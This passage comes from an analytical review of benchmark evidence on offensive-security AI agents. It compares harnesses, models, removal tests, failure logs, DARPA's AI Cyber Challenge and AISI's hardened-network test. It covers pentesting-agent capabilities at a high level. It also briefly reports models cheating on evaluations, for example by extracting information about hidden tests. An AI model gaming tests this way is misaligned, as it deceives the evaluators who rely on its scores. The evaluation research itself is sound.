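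Cost differed more than the number of tasks solved. Claude Code cost three times as much as Codex for the same score. Vats and Golev found a similar pattern outside security in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had its own typical failures with both models. One failed mainly through poor reasoning, another by running out of turns or through problems checking its work, and the third by idling until time ran out.

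Running four harnesses in parallel solved two more tasks than the best single harness, and sharing notes added another two. Neither gain can be statistically significant on the exact test. There is also little reason to credit the second gain to sharing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list five tasks that the team solved only with shared notes, but CAI solved three of them without ever reading or writing notes, so at most two of the five successes can have depended on sharing. The reported changes are also inconsistent with the totals, since five gains and one loss would raise the number of solved tasks from 17 to 21, not 19.

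An appendix to the paper gives scores that conflict with the main results. It lists 18 tasks solved by Claude Code, 20 by Codex, 17 by GCAI and 19 by CAI, with 29 solved by at least one of them. These scores may be left over from earlier runs, since the main results come from after a fix to the anti-cheating measures. The discussion recommends adding the most unusual harness to a team even if it scores poorly alone. That advice fits the appendix scores better than the main results, in which GCAI solves no task that the other three miss.

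The most important missing comparison is four runs of the same harness. In earlier company tests, which the paper reproduces, alias2-mini solved 16 tasks with up to three attempts at each. Four different harnesses together solved 17. The tests had different limits, but most of the benefit of combining harnesses could come from trying more than once.

### More attempts instead of more components

Codex's results on XBOW also raise the possibility that running a plain agent twice might solve as many challenges as building a specialised one. With GPT-5, Codex solved 81 challenges at least once in two passes, one more than MAPTA's published score. With GPT-5.2, it solved 92, compared with about 88 for PentestGPT v2.

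However, rerunning only the 34 challenges that Codex failed on its first pass with GPT-5 would add about $13, judging by the average costs of its solved and failed runs, for a total of about $41. MAPTA solved almost as many challenges in one pass for $21. It would probably solve more on a second attempt too, so these figures show that retries can make up for a harness's disadvantage, but not that the disadvantage disappears when both harnesses get the same number of attempts.

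Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured what extra computing time can do for a fixed agent. They started with the baseline agent from NYU CTF Bench, running on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, it solved 58% on average in one attempt of up to 20 rounds. They then tried five ways to improve it without outside help or a stronger model:

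| Method | What it changes | Computing time on H100 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The number of independent tries | 8 hours allow 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| Longer attempts | The maximum number of rounds | 2.5 hours at 40 rounds, where gains stop |
| Prompt refinement | The task prompt, after each failure | 8 hours allow 15 attempts |
| Self-training | The model, using its own successful runs | 7.1 hours, including the final test |
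| Workflow refinement | The harness, using scores on practice tasks | About 2.1 hours per new version |

With eight hours of computing time, costing less than $36, the agent's best score was over 81% of tasks solved, more than 40% higher than the baseline. A component that raised the score from 58% to 80% in a study with unequal budgets might therefore help no more than the extra computing time would on its own.

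Running the agent for more than 40 rounds did not help. It often got stuck repeating the same command, and the transcript could fill the context window. Longer runs did help Naptime, perhaps because its tools gave the model more things to try.

The best method was prompt refinement, which gives the model a small memory between attempts. After a failed run, the same model reads the transcript and writes down one thing to stop doing and one to three things to try. The harness adds this advice to the task prompt for the next attempt. Fifteen attempts with this advice did better than 33 independent ones at the same cost. This is good evidence that a component can help more than the retries it replaces. However, it comes from one model and 36 fairly easy tasks, and the playbook of lessons in the CyberEvolver comparison did worse than plain retries with three of four models.

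Self-training changes the model rather than the harness, but it shows why first-attempt and best-of-k scores can rank agents differently. Wei and colleagues trained the model on only 33 successful runs from the practice tasks. After five rounds, it did better on the test tasks at every number of attempts. After ten rounds, it did better on the first attempt at the practice tasks, but its answers became less varied and further attempts helped less.

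Workflow refinement comes closest to what the designers of specialised agents do. The model proposed new versions of the harness and tested them on practice tasks. Some did better than the original, but scores varied widely between versions, and testing each one was expensive. Wei and colleagues ran each version five times and reported the best average, so part of the improvement may be luck. They found that attackers with a small budget would gain more from changes made during the attack, such as retrying with better prompts.

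Retries work this well only because a CTF environment lets the agent start again and checks whether the flag is right. Wei and colleagues distinguish these environments from *stateful* ones, where earlier actions have lasting effects. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or a firewall may block the attacker's address. The agent then can't simply start again, so the researchers count only first-attempt success. MAPTA's 9.6-point lead over an average Codex pass is therefore more relevant to a test on a live network than Codex's higher total after two passes.

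## The same component tested on several models

Most of the tests so far measured a component with a single model. New models appear every few months, so a designer also needs to know whether the component's effect *transfers* to another model. In the weakest form of transfer, the component helps both models or hurts both. In a stronger form, the size of the effect also stays the same. A designer who can add only one component may care more about rank, which transfers if the most useful component with the old model is still the most useful with the new one.

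In the removal tests on K-Repro, the agent that reproduces Linux kernel bugs, removing the developers' description of the fix caused the largest loss with both models, but the loss was bigger with the stronger one. Removing the command-line utilities hurt one model and slightly helped the other, so even the direction of that effect may depend on the model.

Whether a component's effect is the same size across models also depends on how the effect is measured. For example, a component that prevents a third of each model's failures would raise one model's success rate from 40% to 60% and another's from 85% to 90%. Measured in percentage points, the gain is 20 for the first model and 5 for the second.

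Showing that two models respond differently takes more data than showing that a component works. The quantity to estimate is the difference between two effects:

T = (A with the component − A without it) − (B with the component − B without it)

where A and B are the two models' scores. If both effects are equally noisy, the standard error of T is about 1.4 times that of either one. A significant gain with one model and an insignificant gain with the other is therefore not enough to show that the models differ.

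### Four versions of the Cybench agent

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran four versions of their Cybench agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both long outdated. The standard version writes a reflection, a plan, a thought and a log before each command, and each command has to finish before the next one starts. The second version writes only the command. The third types into a terminal that stays open, so it can use interactive programs. The fourth can search the web. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each version solved, counting the best of three attempts:

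| Version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 (17.5%) | 7 (17.5%) |
| Command only | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Persistent terminal | 8 (20.0%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Web search | 8 (20.0%) | 6 (15.0%) |

The terminal and web search each helped Claude and hurt GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effects of a harness depend on the model. The table alone is weak evidence for that, because the largest change is three tasks, too few to be significant on an exact McNemar test. In a separate test with one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved five tasks with the standard version instead of seven, so the number of attempts affected its score about as much as the components did.

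Partial-credit scores are better evidence that the terminal hurt GPT-4o. The researchers split the tasks into questions, and GPT-4o's average score on these questions fell from 40.1% with the standard version to 27.1% with the terminal. Claude's score barely changed (51.1% to 49.1%), but when guided by the questions, it found the final answer in 11 tasks with the terminal and 7 without it.

Part of GPT-4o's drop comes from a mistake visible in the logs. In the terminal version, the model has to end each command with a newline character, which acts as the Enter key. Claude did this every time, but GPT-4o did it inconsistently. In one attempt, GPT-4o left the newline out, saw no output and wrote that the terminal seemed to have a serious problem. It took eight more steps to add the newline, then went back to leaving it out. An attempt lasts at most 15 steps, and a question in the guided mode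 only 5, so this mistake can use up most of a run.

A harness that pressed Enter automatically would have avoided this problem. Some of GPT-4o's loss therefore comes from this tool's format and is weak evidence about interactive terminals in general. Claude did use the terminal in ways the standard version doesn't allow. Although it didn't solve the hardest task, it interrupted a slow network scan, ran a narrower one and connected to the target, which the standard version had failed to reach.

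Web search helped Claude on a task that required several rounds of messages with a server. Claude searched for how to do this, read about Python's networking functions and wrote a script that used them. Those functions were almost certainly in its training data, so the search probably served as a reminder.

Having the agent write only the command was the only change that lowered the number of solved tasks with both models. On one task, the flag came in several pieces. GPT-4o's standard version identified the first piece as incomplete and kept looking, whereas all three command-only attempts submitted it as the whole flag. Removing the other written fields also removed some of the agent's memory, because its prompt contains only its last three responses and the log field repeats every earlier command. A command-only agent therefore has no record of what it did four steps ago, and in one run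 it kept printing the same files. However, GPT-4o's partial-credit score rose from 40.1% to 44.4% without the fields, so even this change may not consistently lower performance.

### Do better models erase the differences between harnesses?

Deng and colleagues argue that existing harnesses mostly make up for weaknesses of 2023-era models. Summaries help with short context windows, separate roles help a model that can't follow long instructions, and retrieval helps one that lacks information about its tools. If this is right, the harnesses should score more alike as models improve.

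They tested five systems on the 104 XBOW challenges, and later ran four of them again with newer models. They left Cochise out of the second test because it specialises in Active Directory networks. The table gives the percentage solved:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (original) | 27 | 42 | 45 | 53 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 43 | 50 |
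| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 52 | 61 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 48 | 56 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | | |
| Highest minus lowest | 12 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Deng and colleagues divide the gap by the lowest score, which gives a relative spread of 44% with GPT-4o (12/27) and 22.5% with GPT-5 (9/40). They take this drop as evidence that the systems converge. But the gap fell by only three points, or about three challenges, and scores in their later tests varied by 2 to 3 points between trials. The relative spread fell largely because the lowest score rose from 27 to 40. If the gap had stayed at 12 points, the relative spread would still have dropped to 30% (12/40).

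With GPT-4o, the worst system failed 20% more often than the best. It failed 18% more often with GPT-5 and 28% more often with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, where the gap in points also rose back to 11. The four systems therefore didn't converge steadily as the model improved.

PentestAgent ranked first with GPT-5 and in all six later configurations, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with and without thinking. VulnBot, PentestGPT and AutoPT followed in that order each time. Only the order with GPT-4o was clearly different. The stable order is good evidence that a complete harness's rank can transfer between recent models, although it doesn't show which component is responsible. The results also fit poorly with the claim about retrieval, because PentestAgent, the only one of the five that Deng and colleagues list as using retrieval, moved from joint second with GPT-4o to first with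 GPT-5.

PentestGPT v2 also kept its lead over these systems across models, beating the best of the four by 24 to 31 points in all six later configurations.

On the 13 practice machines, the five systems compromised 4 to 6 machines each with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, four of them compromised 7 to 8, while Cochise stayed at 4. Deng and colleagues report that the gap between the highest and lowest results shrank from two machines to one, but their GPT-5 figure leaves out Cochise. With all five systems included, the gap grew from two machines to four.

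The GOAD scores are too close to zero to settle the question. With GPT-4o, Cochise took over one of the five hosts and the other four systems took over none. With GPT-5, Cochise took over two and the others took over one each. Cochise also led with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the other two models tested, but never by more than one host.

### What a new model adds by itself

Dhakal and colleagues kept Codex and its default prompt the same and changed only the GPT model, apart from raising the spending limit each time. Each model attempted the 104 XBOW challenges twice:

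| Model | Limit per challenge | Average solved per pass | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 (67.3%) | 81 | $27.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 83 (79.8%) | 92 | $50.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 (92.3%) | 99 | $69.53 |

Each new model solved 13 more challenges per pass than the one before. MAPTA led Codex by ten challenges with GPT-5, and PentestGPT v2 led by three to five with GPT-5.2. Waiting for the next model would have raised a plain agent's score more than switching to either specialised harness.

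The higher limits probably account for some of these gains. But failed GPT-5 runs cost $0.505 on average, so at least a third of them must have ended before reaching the $0.75 limit and would not have benefited from a higher one. Dhakal and colleagues count 89 challenges that GPT-5.5 would still have solved under the lower limit of $0.75 and 93 under $1.50, but they don't say whether these totals cover one pass or both. At equal limits, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5 by 19 challenges and GPT-5.2 by 10 if the totals cover one pass, but only by 8 and 1 if they cover both.

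However, GPT-5.5 used only 103 million tokens over its two passes to get its score, compared with 289 million for GPT-5.2, and its median run took 54 seconds instead of 106. It still cost more to run because its tokens were more expensive.

With newer models, Codex also caught up on server-side template injection, where the specialised harness MAPTA had its largest lead. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 85% of these challenges and Codex solved 50%. Codex then solved 81% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5. There are only 13 such challenges, but a plain agent with a better model could solve them without whatever gave MAPTA its advantage.

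Nobody in this comparison ran MAPTA's design with GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that it would be useless with that model. XBOW may now be too easy to test this. Codex with GPT-5.5 leaves eight challenges unsolved per pass, so a component that gained ten with GPT-5 cannot repeat that gain. Good harnesses will get similar scores on this benchmark from now on, whether or not their components still prevent the same share of failures.

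The model mattered as much in tests by Bouchari and colleagues. Their executor alone solved 9 of 30 challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5, and adding an evaluator and a planner did not raise the GPT-5 total. The gain from the new model is significant on the exact test unless GPT-5 missed at least six of the nine challenges that GPT-4.1 solved. The average cost per run also fell, from $1.43 to $0.90. They report no result for the planner with GPT-4.1, so their tests don't show whether a weaker model gains more from it.

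### Tests on more recent models

The closest thing to a late-2026 replication in penetration testing is a test of memory. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of PentestGPT a record of which parts of the target had already been explored. The older version ran on Kimi K2.5, with a person typing in its commands, and the newer, fully autonomous one ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

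The record could not have improved either system's success rate, because both systems already solved every machine used to test it. The researchers tested it in the older system on only one easy machine, which that system solved in all five trials without it. The autonomous system solved all three of its machines in every trial, with or without the record. The record was also meant to stop the agent from exploring the same thing twice, but the autonomous system never repeated a task even without it.

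The test does measure the overhead of keeping the record. In the older system, the model wrote the record itself, and its reasoning time per cycle nearly tripled, from 99 to 287 seconds. In the autonomous system, ordinary code wrote the record, so the overhead was small. On one machine, the average number of planning decisions fell from 9.0 to 6.3. Lovelace and colleagues reasonably treat this as noise, because there were only three trials per condition and no repeated work to prevent.

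Tests outside security cover more combinations of models and harnesses. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared a minimal coding agent with three fuller harnesses, using four models on 58 chains of coding requests. Of the 12 combinations of model and fuller harness, five did clearly worse than the minimal agent and seven showed no clear difference.

The direction of the effect was therefore consistent, but its size varied. Both models solved 32 chains with the minimal agent. GPT-5.6 solved as many in one of the fuller harnesses, while GLM-5.3-Flash solved 17 fewer in another. GLM also broke required functionality far more often in all three fuller harnesses. Its score with the minimal agent did not predict how it would respond to a different harness.

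*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger comparison of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the harness made absolute scores harder to predict, but the rank order remained stable.

On AI research tasks, the harness mainly affected consistency, as Bouchari and colleagues also found. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 in three harness settings, and the models ranked in the same order in each. Switching away from Claude Code raised the average over three runs by about 0.05 for Kimi and by less than 0.02 for GPT-5.5.

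This stability may not hold on other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely harnesses agree when ranking the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very imprecise (0.004 to 0.577). A security team can't assume that harnesses will agree as closely on its own benchmark as they did on CORE-Bench Hard.

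### Three explanations

One explanation is that each component makes up for something the model does badly, so its effect should shrink as the model improves. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a paper about machine-learning engineering, offers a hypothesis for future work: models learn to do what the harness used to do for them because developers increasingly train them inside a coding-agent loop and reward them for planning, running code and debugging over many turns.

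Codex's progress on template injection fits this explanation, but the persistent gaps between Deng and colleagues' four older systems do not. The main result of *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) does not fit it either. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* added a small "stop and report" procedure to a Codex-based agent, which raised the average score in all four configurations of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark. The procedure used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The paper also finds that GPT-5.6 still benefits from ways of organising its work that it had the information and tools to devise itself.

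The opposite explanation is that some components help only models strong enough to use them. GPT-4o's trouble with the terminal is one example. Naptime's tools may be another, since they helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo on buffer overflows. The ability a model needs can be narrow, though. Claude and GPT-4o solved the same number of tasks with the standard Cybench agent, and their results with the terminal differed partly because of one character.

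A better interface can sometimes let smaller models benefit from a component. In *CTIFoundry* (2026), an agent for researching cyber threats, smaller models often failed to follow written procedures in the system prompt but reliably followed the same text in the user's message. If researchers had run a removal test only with the procedures in the system prompt, they would have concluded that small models can't benefit from them.

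D-CIPHER's auto-prompter fits neither pattern well. Removing it seemed to help Claude and slightly hurt GPT-4o, but both differences may be chance. Both explanations can also apply to the same component as models improve, if a weak model can't use it, a better one gains from it, and a still better one no longer needs it. Comparing two models can show only a rise or a fall, so detecting this pattern takes at least three models, tested in the same harness and scoring away from the benchmark's floor and ceiling.

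A third kind of component supplies information or state that a model cannot get from training, however capable it is, such as a password it found an hour ago that has since left its context, or the contents of a private database. Such a component should keep helping as models improve, as long as the task needs that information and the agent has no other way to get it.

CTIFoundry tested GPT-5.4 with all four combinations of typed lookup tools and written procedures, which separates the effect of looked-up information from that of guidance. On two tasks whose answers are recorded links between databases, removing the tools cut the scores from 1.00 to 0.35 and from 0.95 to 0.50. On a task that required matching a written report to a category, removing them made almost no difference, and most of the gain came from the written procedure. Removing the fix description in K-Repro, which also takes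 away information the task depends on, caused a large loss with both models.

A knowledge base can matter much less when the agent has another way to detect attacks. *NetAgent* (2026) describes an agent that looks for attacks in network traffic and runs on GPT-5.5 by default. Removing its knowledge base of attacks lowered its detection score by 5 points out of 100 when it also had trained classifiers, and by 69 points when it didn't. The model was the same in both cases, so a small loss in a removal test doesn't necessarily mean that the model is capable enough to do without the component.

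## What failure logs and deployed systems add

Removing a component shows how much the score changes, but not what went wrong in failed runs. Researchers look for that in logs of the agent's commands and the responses to them. Competitions and deployments add evidence from software and networks closer to real targets. These sources can suggest which component to test next, but they rarely measure its effect.

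### 200 failed runs

Deng and colleagues based the design of PentestGPT v2 on 200 failed runs, 40 from each of the five older systems they tested. Two researchers sorted the failures independently, forming categories as they read, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper gives no figure for how often they agreed at first.

A failure counted as a *capability gap* if the agent described the right attack but couldn't carry it out, for example because it got the tool's syntax wrong. It counted as a *complexity barrier*, or planning failure, if the agent had used its tools successfully earlier in the run but still lost track of what to do.

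| Failure | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **All capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Forgot something it had found, such as a password | 18% |
| Committed too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Completed single stages but failed to connect them | 12% |
| **All planning failures** | **58%** |

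The mix of failure types depends on the length of the task. Capability gaps made up 68% of failures on XBOW's short challenges, while planning failures made up 79% on the GOAD network, where attacks are longer.

The overall split therefore depends on how many runs came from each benchmark. Deng and colleagues say they sampled proportionally, but XBOW supplies about 85% of the targets. If 85% of the failed runs had come from XBOW, at least 58% of all failures would have been capability gaps, rather than 42%. If failures were coded the same way throughout, XBOW supplied at most 62% of the sample. The finding that most failures concern planning may just reflect a sample with many long tasks.

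The researchers checked these categories by adding tool documentation to the original PentestGPT, which raised its XBOW score from 27% to 38%. The gain confirms that some failures come from missing knowledge, but the documentation fixed only about 15% of the failures, well below the 68% figure. Fixing 68% would have raised the score to about 77%. Better tools might fix more, but in the build-up test, typed tools and skills fixed only about 30% of the base agent's failures.

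### Do the categories fit the remedy too well?

Deng and colleagues say they classified each run before trying any remedy, so they didn't simply label a failure by what later fixed it. But the failure categories closely match the parts of PentestGPT v2. Its typed tools address capability gaps. In its difficulty index, the success rate addresses early commitment, the evidence score addresses the balance between exploring and attacking, and the context measure addresses forgetting. Deng and colleagues don't say whether the two coders already had this design in mind.

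Applying the coding rule also takes judgment. The original PentestGPT's repeated attempts to crack a password on Falafel look like early commitment, but PentestGPT v2 got past that point partly by using retrieved documentation, so the older agent may also have lacked knowledge. On GOAD, PentestGPT v2 identified the right attack on the fifth host but failed to carry it out because of token limits. Under the rule, that failure resembles a capability gap, although the planner should keep the agent from reaching those limits.

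A fairer test would apply both remedies to both groups of runs. If the categories identify different causes, documentation should fix many capability gaps and few planning failures, and a better planner should do the opposite. The documentation check covers one remedy and one agent, and its results don't show which group the newly solved challenges came from. Deng and colleagues report in their introduction that difficulty assessment cut planning failures from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged. That would be close to the right test, but their evaluation section gives no details.

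Independent evidence is scarce. The survey by He and colleagues attributes 19.7% of failures in VulnBot, one of the five systems, to tool errors. That is roughly in line with the 26% for missing tools and wrong syntax, though the categories may differ. The survey also includes the PentestGPT v2 study, but Deng co-authored both.

### What a score hides

Failed runs all score zero, whether the agent lost a password, repeated a useless command or never opened the right tool. Deng and colleagues separated some of these problems in a test of long prompts on three older models. Once the context was more than 40% full, 42% of failures came from ignoring earlier information, 31% from inventing tool output and 27% from running a plausible but wrong command. A memory store might help with ignored information, while a check against the real output would be more useful for invented output.

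Successful runs also need checking, because the model may have cheated. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR thinks the harness's prompts can affect how often this happens, so a component could appear to raise a model's ability when it only makes cheating more likely. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

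Counting failures doesn't show which repair would raise the score most. The gain from a repair depends on three quantities:

gain = share of runs with the problem × chance that the repair prevents it × chance that the run then succeeds

Fixing a less common failure can add more successes than fixing a more common one. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs fail after losing a password and 20 fail because of wrong syntax. A memory store prevents 90% of the lost passwords, but several hard steps remain, so only 10% of those runs then succeed, which adds about four successes. Typed tools prevent 75% of the syntax errors, and 60% of those runs then succeed, which adds nine.

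In *FuzzingBrain V2*, the verifier rejected 938 of 1,034 suspected flaws as false alarms, so wrong suspicions were by far the system's most common error. Yet without the verifier, the system lost only six of its 36 finds. Similarly, the evaluator's rejection rates in the logs of Bouchari and colleagues measure how often it intervened, but not how many runs succeeded because of it.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

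The largest public test of vulnerability hunting in real code is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching widely used open-source programs for vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted, and trying to repair them without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

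Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined all seven systems' code and the competition's records. Some of the paper's authors also worked on one of the finalists, Fuzzing Brain. They conclude that stability explains most of the gap in scores:

| Team | Finding flaws | Repairing flaws | Final score | Problem during the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | Failed silently on one Java project |
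| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | Stalled after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | Stalled after the fourth phase; many invalid submissions |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 | Many invalid submissions |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 | Wrong budget setting for language models |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 | Submission bug lost most repair points |
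| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 | Ran out of memory and stopped |

(The remaining points came from assessing warnings and linking related findings, minus penalties for inaccurate submissions.)

Two of the stalls probably happened because one challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled files, enough to crash a system that didn't manage its storage carefully. Part of Team Atlanta's lead came from staying active throughout, so someone comparing designs by final score might give too much credit to its eight repair agents.

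Invalid submissions also changed the ranking. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but only 31.7% of its repairs were valid. It lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Theori could have placed second if it had caught more of the invalid repairs before submitting them.

The results don't favour any particular set of components. Shellphish had 53 components and the widest range of techniques, but finished fifth. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing, used language models for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs, and earned the second-highest score for finding flaws. But its system was also more stable than several others, so its score doesn't prove that fuzzing was the better method. To measure what the language models contributed, a team would have had to run its system with and without them on the same programs.

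The finalists' own totals have the same limitation, because they describe whole systems. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown, and repaired 14. In a later comparison on 40 vulnerabilities from the final, *FuzzingBrain V2* found 36, Team Atlanta's system 29, Claude Code 26 and the original Fuzzing Brain 14. Version 2's lead over Claude Code is statistically significant on the exact McNemar test, even if Claude Code found all four vulnerabilities that version 2 missed. But unless both ran the same model, the lead may not be due to the harness.

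### CyberGym and one company's build-up test

*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Its 1,507 tasks come from 188 projects. In the main version, the agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the repaired one.

The security company depthfirst published a step-by-step account of its agent's gains on this benchmark. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* is a vendor's report, and the company sells a system of this kind. It developed the agent on 50 tasks:

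| Step | Approximate success rate | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | |
| Baseline with GPT-5 | 30% | Model |
| Explanation of how the program runs | 38% | Task information |
| File editor and recompile tool | 41% | Tools |
| Separate instrumentation agent | 48% | Role and preparation |
| Sub-agents for small tasks | 51% | Roles |

Of the 29 points gained, 8 came from the model, 8 from information about the task, and 13 from tools and roles. Each step is a gain of at most about four tasks, which is too few to be significant on the exact test if depthfirst ran each version once. The total gain with GPT-5 is more convincing, at about ten tasks.

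When an input failed to crash the program, the agent often wrongly decided that the test setup was broken and stopped looking. The new prompt explained that the right input would crash the program, and the agent kept trying. These few added sentences raised the score more than the recompile tool did, much as one extra sentence had helped Gemini 1.5 Flash in Naptime.

The recompile tool let the agent insert debugging messages into the program and run it again. depthfirst had also tried the GDB debugger but found it too unwieldy for a model to use reliably. The recompile tool added only about three points at first because, as the logs show, the agent often ignored it and guessed at inputs instead. depthfirst then had a separate agent trace data through the program and insert messages before the main agent began. The score rose by seven points, and the main agent used the tool more. Some of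 that gain may come from the new agent's summary or the extra computing time rather than from using the tool.

The complete system solved about 53% of roughly 1,320 other tasks. A test set this large makes the final score fairly precise and suggests the system wasn't overfitted to the 50 development tasks. But depthfirst reports no results for reduced versions of the system on the larger set, so the evidence for what each step contributes still comes only from those 50 tasks.

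depthfirst calculated its headline improvement of 90% by comparing this 53% with the 28% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-5 was the model in both cases, the development score rose from 30% to 51%, an improvement of 70%. depthfirst also acknowledges that its score isn't directly comparable with those of general agents. In the standard setup, the agent sends its inputs to a separate server. depthfirst put the agent in the same environment as the program, so the agent could rebuild and inspect the program, but depthfirst checked the final inputs on the unmodified version. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor benchmark, now gives every agent this kind of access.

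Scoring rules may also affect how much a batch tool raises the score. depthfirst's agent could test up to 50 inputs at once. If any successful input counts, such a tool raises the score partly by allowing more guesses. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) also lets the agent test many inputs, but counts only the one it names as its final answer.

After depthfirst's evaluation, Anthropic reported a score of 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly the same as depthfirst's system scored with GPT-5. depthfirst argues that gains from models and harnesses add up, but checking this requires a score for its system running on Opus 4.5, which is missing. The gains might not fully add up, because Opus 4.5 may already avoid some of the mistakes that depthfirst's changes were meant to correct.

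### PentestGPT v2 in a live competition

Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a HackTheBox season from May to August 2025. The 13 machines were new and their solutions were unavailable until the season ended, so memorised solutions are a much smaller concern than on the retired machines used elsewhere in the study. The agent took control of 10 machines: all four easy ones, all four medium ones and two of the three hard ones. It failed on both machines rated "insane", the top difficulty category. It ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants.

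This is good evidence that the complete system can solve unfamiliar machines, but it doesn't show how many the same model would have solved with only a shell and a short-term memory. In the build-up test, the base agent compromised 8 of 13 retired machines, so a score of 10 might be possible without the special components. The machines and models differed, though, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

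Testing a reduced version of the agent on the same 13 machines would have helped, but only a large difference would have been significant in an exact test. The reduced version could have solved at most four machines, assuming it solved none that the full agent missed. The three failures don't identify a missing component either. Deng and colleagues say the agent ran out of attack paths to try, which could mean it lacked knowledge, dropped the right path too early or used a model that wasn't good enough.

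They also take the perfect score on easy and medium machines as a sign that the agent is ready for typical company networks. But an agent with a 70% chance of solving each machine would still solve all eight about 6% of the time. Competition machines also have an intended solution and no defenders. Like Big Sleep's discoveries in open-source software, the result is for the whole system and doesn't show which part made it possible.

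### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a hardened network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as containing three separate Active Directory forests. The agent started without login details and had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password in the research domain.

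Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Deng and colleagues argue that better models alone don't remove planning failures. If AISI ran all three models in the same harness, Zero Energy is strong evidence against a broad version of that claim, because changing the model alone turned consistent failure into consistent success on a long attack. The Astra models also built and repaired their own tools during the runs, which suggests that a strong model needs fewer ready-made tools.

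The result still doesn't mean the harness was unimportant. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even if much of that was the same text read repeatedly, something probably had to condense or store the history of a 15-hour run. The success rate doesn't show whether Astra would have succeeded with a simpler memory, or whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with a better one.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high on interactive puzzles when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Those puzzles are very different from a network attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy could also depend partly on such settings, which is worth testing. AISI says that better harnesses, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

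A setup error made the task easier than intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the runs provide little evidence about how an agent would get in. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no defenders to respond. These conditions limit what can be inferred from the success rate about real companies, whichever harness the agent uses.

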